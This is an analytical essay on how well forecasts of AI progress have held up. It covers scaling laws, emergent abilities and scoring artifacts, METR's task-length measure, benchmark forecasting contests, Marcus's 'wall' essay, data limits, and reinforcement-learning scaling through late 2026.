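The same disagreement came up that autumn in a debate about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the debate back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that the change would be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution. In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and expected fairly smooth trends, and each thought GPT-3 fitted his own view.

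Matthew Barnett, who had been charting the progress of language models, sided with Christiano. On a graph of the best perplexity on Penn Treebank over time, GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Barnett didn't find that very impressive and suggested that OpenAI had been good at marketing, but later withdrew the word "marketing".

Gwern, who believed in scaling more firmly than almost anyone, was scathing about this. Gwern said that the only marketing had been posting a paper. More importantly, nobody cared about perplexity for its own sake, and nobody could use the line on Barnett's graph to predict the things that mattered, such as the loss at which a model would learn from examples, write useful programs, support a profitable company or break into computers. Nobody had written in 2018 that few-shot learning would appear at around 100 billion parameters. Gwern thought the smooth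 curve was the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which rises steeply and then levels off, so extending the curve doesn't show which ability comes next.

Barnett answered that researchers do study how perplexity relates to other measures. Google had found that human ratings of its chatbot's replies, for how sensible and specific they were, rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. Barnett also found it a little suspicious that the quantities that changed smoothly were always easy to measure and the ones that jumped were always hard. He said that if Gwern and Yudkowsky expected surprises, they should name a measurable one and bet on it.

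Christiano thought Gwern was attacking a position few people held, since forecasters usually extrapolate performance on tasks they care about. Christiano offered to make predictions about benchmarks, revenue or the jobs AI would do, and said he would be sceptical of anyone who rejected all of these and couldn't suggest a better measure. Yudkowsky replied that the events he cared about were more like the Moon landing, which nobody could have dated by extrapolating the growth of the human brain. He admitted that such milestones are much easier to recognise afterwards than to define in advance, which made it hard for him to bet.

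Another participant used the game of Go to show what forecasts of language models lacked. A forecaster could extend the trend in Go programs' ratings and estimate when they would match the best professionals, so the first victory over a champion would be sudden but expected. Forecasters could also extend the trend for language models, but they didn't know which points on it corresponded to particular abilities.

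I think Gwern was right that we can't predict from perplexity when an ability will arrive, so I also agree with Christiano that we should measure the ability itself.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some of the people who had discovered the scaling laws agreed with Gwern about the laws' limits. Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei contributed to Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper that argued that overall loss is predictable but specific abilities are not, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts.

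They gave three examples from published results. The first was GPT-3's sudden improvement at three-digit addition. The second was DeepMind's Gopher on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gets 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. In the third, the share of programs from a Google model that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size. This example is less convincing because the increase, though steep, was roughly proportional to the increase in size and hardly a sudden jump.

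Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that a developer may not think to test for an ability. To show this, they asked language models to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, a use they explicitly opposed. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody had trained the model for this task, and nobody could tell from its loss that it could make these predictions or that they would be unfair.

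*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), popularized the term "emergent abilities". The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Its appendix lists 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across several sciences. A few examples from the main text show how widely the scale at which abilities appear varies.

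| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working, after fine-tuning | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Better results on maths word problems from writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
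| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 scored no better than chance on the test in the last row because it reads only from left to right. PaLM reads the same way. The version with 62 billion parameters, which used about as much compute as GPT-3, also scored at chance. The version with 540 billion did clearly better, so GPT-3's failure was not due to a limit of the left-to-right design.

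The threshold for an ability can differ between models, though. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one reason. The thresholds also depend on judgement. Wei and colleagues count three-digit arithmetic as present at 13 billion parameters, a size at which GPT-3 got only 8% of the additions right.

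### Are the jumps in the models or in the scoring?

Wei and colleagues checked whether small models were really making no progress. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers as well as its score. The loss fell steadily on all six, even at sizes where the score stayed near chance, so the small models were improving in a way the score didn't measure. But the falling loss didn't indicate the size at which the score would start to rise.

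Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. The arithmetic is the same as in janus's reply. If a model gives each correct token a probability of *p*, it gets an *L*-token answer right with a probability of about *p*^*L*.

| Loss on the answer (nats per token) | Chance of each token being right | Chance of a 5-token answer being right | Chance of a 100-token answer being right |
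|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 3% | about 0 |
| 0.36 | 70% | 17% | about 0 |
| 0.11 | 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

The loss and the chance per token change gradually, but the values in the last column stay near zero and then rise sharply to close to their maximum. A score that gives credit for each correct token would rise smoothly in both cases.

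Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this in three ways. They rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by counting how many tokens were wrong, and the sharp jumps became smooth improvements. In BIG-Bench, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model ranked the right option first. They also deliberately produced an apparent jump in a vision model by applying a stricter scoring method. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, nobody had previously reported emergent abilities in vision models, whose developers use less strict methods.

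This is good evidence that many of the jumps reveal little about what goes on inside a model, but it doesn't explain all of them. Wei and colleagues had already tried scores that give partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same point in a small model's training. Because that change happened within one training run, it doesn't show that abilities jump as models grow. Zhao sensibly proposes taking a claim of emergence more seriously if it survives changes to the score, the prompt and the mix of easy and hard questions, and if researchers can find a new mechanism inside the larger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

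For a forecaster, the harsh score often matters most. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a bank needs its sums to be exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some underlying quantity usually changes smoothly as models grow, which makes prediction possible in principle. To predict a useful ability, someone still has to find the right quantity before training the large model and know what level of it the ability requires.

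### Predicting a score before training

OpenAI did this for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it predicted how often the model would write correct programs on part of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It fitted the formula

average of −log(pass rate) = α × *C*^(−*k*),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that work, *C* is compute, and α and *k* are constants. The left-hand side has the same form as a loss. If a model solves three problems on 50%, 20% and 5% of its attempts, the values are 0.69, 1.61 and 3.00, and the average is 1.77. OpenAI had in effect turned a harsh score into a smooth one by sampling many attempts at each problem.

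OpenAI's predictions came close, and because it registered them before training finished, they are better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But a pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every one of the smaller models sometimes solved, and it left out the 15 hardest. The method could predict how reliable an existing ability would become, but not when a model would gain an ability that the small models lacked, which was what Gwern had asked for. OpenAI also notes that larger models sometimes do worse on an individual problem.

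*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 5% and the best wrong answer 4%, and a larger model gives them 8% and 9%. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.0 to 2.5 nats, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher has to predict how the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers change with scale, which ordinary scaling laws don't describe. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in LaMDA, where right and wrong answers became more probable together until, at a certain model size, their probabilities diverged and the score jumped.

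*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends these forecasts to longer answers and predicts the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100, so a large *k* can reveal an ability long before a single attempt would. The study compared forecasts based on compute, on parameters and tokens, and on the probability models assigned to a correct reference solution. All three predicted the results of the model trained with the most compute about equally well, but the fit based on reference solutions was stable over about five powers of ten of compute, and the others over roughly two. Loss is therefore a useful guide when researchers measure it on the task itself.

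Performance also depends on the prompt. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of text in the prompt to the formula, and fits it to the results of Llama 2 models on arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. This partly addresses nostalgebraist's complaint that few-shot scores mix a model's ability with the clarity of the request. None of these studies uses the average loss on web text to predict which new abilities will appear.

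### Measuring the length of tasks

METR took the more direct route of tracking ability itself. In March 2025 it published a measure based on how long tasks take people. Its researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took skilled people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. They ran AI systems from GPT-2 onwards on the same tasks, and for each system fitted

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

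where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. A system with a horizon of one hour might succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20% of the time on five-hour ones.

The best system in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours. The seven-month trend would have given less than three hours, which is below even the bottom of that range.

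The most immediate problem with the measure is that METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best systems. Small changes in the results therefore moved the estimate a lot, which helps explain the wide range. Longer tasks are expensive to create because METR has to pay people to spend days or weeks on them.

Critics also question what the horizon means outside the test. Most of the tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check, while real work often has unclear goals and depends on other people. METR found that systems did worse on its messier tasks, although they were improving on those at a similar rate. The human completion times came largely from people new to the code, who can take several times as long as someone who maintains it. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, although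 they believed the tools had sped them up.

A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. In the 2025 study, the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%. METR's tests can't reliably measure the horizon for 99%, because a few mistakes in the tasks would heavily distort the result.

METR's trend, unlike Kaplan's curves, is plotted against release date. Between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, developers increased compute, improved their data, added reinforcement learning and gave models tools to use, and the trend combines the effects of all these changes. Extending it gives a rough idea of when systems will handle week-long tasks if progress continues as before, but doesn't show how much longer the horizon would be if a laboratory spent ten times as much on training.

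## How have the forecasts on each side turned out?

### A hundred times GPT-3

In July 2020, Andy Jones predicted in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that GPT-3 would trigger projects with budgets a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months." An overhang is a period when people could build a far more capable system but don't, because nobody has realised it would work.

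Jones's argument was mostly about budgets. Jones put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment, and the self-driving company Waymo was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the market. By this reasoning, a $1 billion language model was affordable as soon as executives stopped treating the field as blue-sky research. Jones also considered practical obstacles, such as buying and connecting hundreds of thousands of processors, and thought that some might take longer than months to solve.

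Nine months later no one had announced anything close. Jones called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and now thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely within 18 months, though there was still a substantial chance of a tenfold one. PaLM came close to tenfold a year later. The larger runs followed, according to estimates by Epoch AI:

| Model | Announced | Training operations | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
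| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 |

The compute figures for GPT-4 and Gemini are imprecise, so either could have been the first to pass a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Either way, reaching that level took about three years.

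Jones was right that companies could afford to train a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute, and the estimate of $1 billion was, if anything, too high. Epoch AI infers from benchmark scores that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, used over a hundred times GPT-3's compute, and Amodei has said that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. This also counts against Amodei's own 2023 forecast of billion-dollar models in 2024, at least for Anthropic's models. Jones had dropped everything to work on AI safety after seeing GPT-3 and wrongly assumed that this was a fairly typical reaction, but later couldn't name anyone else who had done the same.

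In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written six months before ChatGPT, Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. A later note calls this the essay's most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT's success panicked those companies into releasing rivals.

Jones also predicted that at a thousand times the size of GPT-3, either a model would be obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities and investment would increase sharply, or it wouldn't and growth would fall back to the slow pace of hardware improvement. Grok-3 passed that size without clearly being better than people at such a range of activities, but spending kept rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026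 alone.

### Steinhardt's contest

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score by any AI system on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were for language models. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems on which the record was then 6.9%, and MMLU is the collection of exam questions on which Chinchilla later beat Gopher.

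| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had found startlingly fast, but a Google model called Minerva reached that level in 2022.

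The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google published the Minerva result on the day of the deadline. The record had been about 7% until then, so the forecast would have looked too optimistic a day earlier. But the forecasters had given almost no probability to a jump of that size, and a more experienced group did little better. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict what the MATH record would be in 2026. Minerva's score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

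The contestants may also not have been trying very hard, since 60 to 70 of them shared the prizes and the average payout was about $20 per question. But that can't explain Samotsvety's miss.

Steinhardt then made forecasts for June 2023, partly by listing improvements that developers might make and guessing how much each would add. These forecasts did well, with the actual scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU falling at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, while the contest's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

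Afterwards Steinhardt estimated the sources of the year's gain on MATH, which he put at 18 points. He attributed 5 points to a larger model, 4 to a better balance between model size and data, 2 to more training text, and 8 to training the model to write its solutions in separate steps. He subtracted 1 because the model had been trained on less mathematical text than Minerva. On this rough accounting, scale in the sense of the 2020 papers supplied somewhat more than half of the improvement, and a forecaster who knew the next model's loss exactly would still have missed much of the rest.

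### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly about long-run dangers. It closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Participants worked in teams and explained their forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

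| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events given a 10% chance sometimes happen, so one such surprise would mean little. If these four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The outcomes aren't independent, because a single burst of progress in language models would raise all four, so these figures exaggerate how wrong both groups were. But both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts.

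The superforecasters also expected general AI later than the experts did. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives median dates for a system that could pass a two-hour conversation test, answer expert questions, write programs and learn a video game. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Participants argued for late dates partly because scaling laws might stop holding and developers might run out of training text.

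The superforecasters' answers weren't very consistent. In a survey afterwards, only about 26% of them thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was at least 50% likely by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years. I wouldn't put much weight on any of their precise dates. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, while the AI experts gave 9%, and those forecasts have yet to be tested.

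Machine-learning researchers in general also underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, those surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they moved the date to 2025, though models may already have been able to do it that year.

### Did following trends help?

On the 38 tournament questions settled by 2025, individual participants didn't beat a simple program that extended the existing trend. The median of all their forecasts didn't either, though it was much more accurate than a typical individual's. This is decent evidence for extrapolation in general but weak evidence about AI, because the questions also covered weapons and climate technology, and the Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of the program's success to rare events that didn't happen and quantities that change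 slowly. The participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture.

A program that extrapolated from past MATH records in early 2022 would have forecast badly, because the best score had hardly risen. To predict Minerva's result, a forecaster would have had to reason that PaLM was much larger than earlier models, that Google could train it further on mathematical text, and that writing out the steps would help. That reasoning is closer to how Steinhardt made his forecast for 2023 than to extrapolating past scores.

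By the end of 2024, well-informed forecasters had caught up with the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who followed the subject closely. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Level when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
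|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where some forecasters set aside the existing trend because the tasks looked hard. Even people who expected very rapid progress underestimated revenue by nearly half. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

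People in the survey who expected human-level machines before 2030 did no better on these questions than people who expected them later. The tournament's organisers also found that accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to a person's view of long-run risk. So a good record on benchmarks is hardly any reason to trust someone's date for general AI, though it is a reason to trust their next benchmark forecast.

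In 2026, AI progress again outpaced even forecasters who had expected it to be fast. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and came third in the 2025 survey, chose ten tasks and gave AI systems an 80% or 20% chance of managing each by the end of the year. She reviewed these forecasts in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Systems had already finished two Pokémon games, earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, and found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But systems were still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests, and she had no documented case of one organising a child's birthday party.

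### Marcus and the wall

The best-known forecast on the sceptics' side is Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), published in the magazine Nautilus that March. Many people have judged it by its title, but the essay contains four claims that need separate marks:

- Scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law, and might stop holding.
- Getting better at predicting words is different from understanding them.
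- Scaling might already be reaching its limits on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.
- Trustworthy AI will need to combine deep learning with the manipulation of symbols, the rule-based processing that ordinary software does.

Kaplan and colleagues would have accepted the first objection, since they expected their own scaling laws to break down. The second is a fair objection to anyone who treats a lower loss as proof of intelligence.

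The third was a forecast, though Marcus hedged it with "may" and "perhaps". He had some evidence for it. DeepMind had found that toxicity, truthfulness and common sense improved little with size, and a Google paper had concluded that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. On reasoning, the forecast failed less than four months after the essay, when scores on MATH jumped. Marcus was more accurate about trustworthiness, since GPT-4 still invented facts a year later.

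To support the fourth claim, he cited a 2021 contest in which programs played the dungeon game NetHack. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He also listed arithmetic and formal verification (using rules to check that a program or proof is correct) as strengths of symbols.

The best evidence for Marcus here is also one of deep learning's greatest successes. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was over 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose rules let a conventional program check every step. A neural network and a symbolic checker worked together, much as Marcus had recommended. But Lean only checks proofs, so Claude and Alpöge had to find this one themselves, and the essay gave little reason to expect that a network could contribute so much to finding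 it.

In early 2025 Marcus reviewed the essay, conceded that he had written it too soon, and argued that events had since supported much of it. He said its main claim was that adding data and compute to existing designs would not produce AGI. In Fortune (2025), he wrote of the scaling laws, "I always knew it couldn't last forever." That December, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he reported that a growing number of leading researchers had come to agree with him.

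The claim that scaling alone won't reach AGI is much safer than the title's claim of a wall in 2022. The next few models could disprove the wall, and they largely did. The AGI claim could fail only if someone reached AGI by scaling alone, and no large company is now trying to do that. Surveys suggest that most researchers agree with Marcus on this point, but their agreement doesn't test the forecast.

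Enthusiasts for deep learning have also made predictions that did not come true on time. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better at the job within five years. Marcus opened his essay with this advice and wrote that, as of 2022, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

### Running out of text

The objection that text would run short was more quantitative, and Chinchilla strengthened it. Its results imply training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the best amount of text for *C* operations is √(20*C*/6) tokens, or about 32 trillion tokens for a thousand times GPT-3's compute. Jones had estimated 10 trillion from the earlier scaling laws and thought books alone would supply that much, and so did not expect a shortage.

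Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which implies that the need for text grows 2.2-fold a year. After three more years at that rate, developers would want about 360 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public internet holds around 300 trillion tokens of text written by people.

In 2022 the same group had forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026, which proved too early. It later forecast that public text would run out between 2026 and 2032, which is still possible. An informal projection made in 2026 found that there was still enough text for that year's largest models, but that one trained in 2028 might have less than a quarter of what it needed.

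The shortage of text hasn't stopped developers yet, but I consider the objection early rather than refuted. It also assumes that developers will keep using the same kind of text. Patel credited much of the recent improvement to better filtering and model-written text, and a count of the words people have published doesn't account for either.

### The slowdown reports of 2024

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were gaining less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the following February, seemed to confirm these reports. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the model was widely seen as disappointing, and quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. A company has good reason to spend its money elsewhere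 if a very large pretrained model is worse than a smaller one at the work customers pay for.

Whether the scaling laws had failed is less clear. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.178), where *C* is training compute. GPT-4 used 67 times GPT-3's compute, enough to cut that part by about 53%. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used only three times as much as GPT-4, which would cut what remained by 18%. That estimate is rough, but even a tenfold increase would have cut it by only a third. A company that expected GPT-4.5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 was expecting more than the formula predicted.

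Training compute had also nearly stopped growing for a while. By the same estimates, none of the models released in 2024 used more than about twice the compute of GPT-4. People who felt that progress had stalled that year may have been comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute.

In December 2024, about six weeks after the reports of slowing gains, OpenAI announced o3. According to the forecasting survey, it raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to about 72%. The reports may well have been accurate about pretraining, but readers who took them to mean that AI as a whole was slowing down were wrong.

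GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, confirmed that OpenAI had chosen to stop making each numbered GPT roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Transformer calculates that continuing the pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining.

### What developers scaled instead

Models such as o3 depend on two other uses of compute. The first is reinforcement learning after pretraining. A developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question, and has it write many attempts, each perhaps thousands of tokens long. The program marks the final answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. The second is longer reasoning. The model writes pages of working before it answers, so each question uses more compute, and a user can often get a better answer by paying for more of it.

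Reasoning models spend extra compute while answering, which makes the horizontal axis of the 2020 graphs less useful. Epoch AI infers some models' training compute from their benchmark scores, but says it can't do this for reasoning models because of that extra compute.

Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining was still producing gains and that reinforcement learning shows the same scaling. He said other companies had published results in which scores on maths contests rose with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw this pattern on many kinds of tasks. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better as developers train on a broader range of tasks than maths contests, much as language models did when GPT-2 was trained on broader text.

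Outsiders have much less evidence to examine than they did in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues published their formulas and hundreds of measurements, so DeepMind could repeat the work and find the mistake. Amodei gave no exponents. A score also behaves differently from a loss because it can't go above 100%. Contests with checkable answers are the easiest case, and Amodei is less certain about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

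The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the trend but argues that sustaining it takes very large increases in compute. In essays published in 2025, he examined OpenAI's graphs for o1, the predecessor of o3. Using about 100 times more compute to answer questions raised the model's score on a maths contest from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so the same gain from training would take about 10,000 times more compute. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning extracts little information from each attempt. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but if it writes 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning and learns only whether the answer was right, it gets at most one bit of information from the whole attempt.

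Amodei and Ord can both be right. As an invented example, suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a training run's compute and each tenfold increase adds 10 points to a score.

| Reinforcement learning, in units of compute | Pretraining | Total | Increase in total | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | | |
| 10 | 99 | 109 | 9% | 10 points |
| 100 | 99 | 199 | 83% | 10 points |
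| 1,000 | 99 | 1,099 | 452% | 10 points |

The line is perfectly straight, as Amodei describes. The first step is cheap, but by the third the company needs more than five times its previous budget to gain the same 10 points. Ord worries that the quick progress of 2025 came from the cheap steps. If that fully explained it, progress should have slowed noticeably once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the budget. Cotra's scoring of her forecasts suggests that progress had not slowed noticeably by August 2026.

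Part of the reason may be that efficiency also improves. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Ord's figures come from one early model and one kind of test, and they hold the method fixed, while developers change their methods.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

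At a dinner on 19 November 2026, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson how long it would take an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested several more years. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things any more. He woke the next morning to news of the proof. The title is a joke about "stochastic parrots", a phrase that critics of language models, including Marcus, had used to suggest that the models repeat a lot and understand little.

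Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to claims that AI had done it alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months, and Marcus argued that a general intelligence wouldn't have needed him. He also complained that the proof runs to about 250,000 pages and had so far taught mathematicians no general lessons. These criticisms are reasonable, but needing an expert's guidance to settle a problem from 1859 is a very different limitation from those he described in his 2022 essay, such as GPT-3 treating a spoonful of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice as deadly.

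Gwern made a better guess about mathematics at the end of the 2022 predictions. After allowing for one surprise that nobody had planned for, Gwern wrote "Perhaps math?" and suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden advance.

AI models are doing less well at ordinary office work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small organisation judging its own kind of work, but its result fits with the example of Cotra's wedding and with Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor.

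These results are mostly evidence about the second of the three claims, that models gain useful abilities as they scale. In 2022 a sceptic could list many things that larger models still did badly, and much of that list is now out of date. The results provide little evidence about whether loss keeps falling, because leading companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models, and outsiders mostly have to rely on Amodei's statement that pretraining still brings gains.

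The verdict on the third claim, that scale is enough for general intelligence, still depends on what counts as scale. Nobody has tested how far a pure text predictor can go, because OpenAI and its rivals turned to reinforcement learning when pretraining became less cost-effective. Under Amodei's broader definition of scale, the claim is still being tested. Models can now help prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they have not yet passed Epoch AI's test for an ordinary job.
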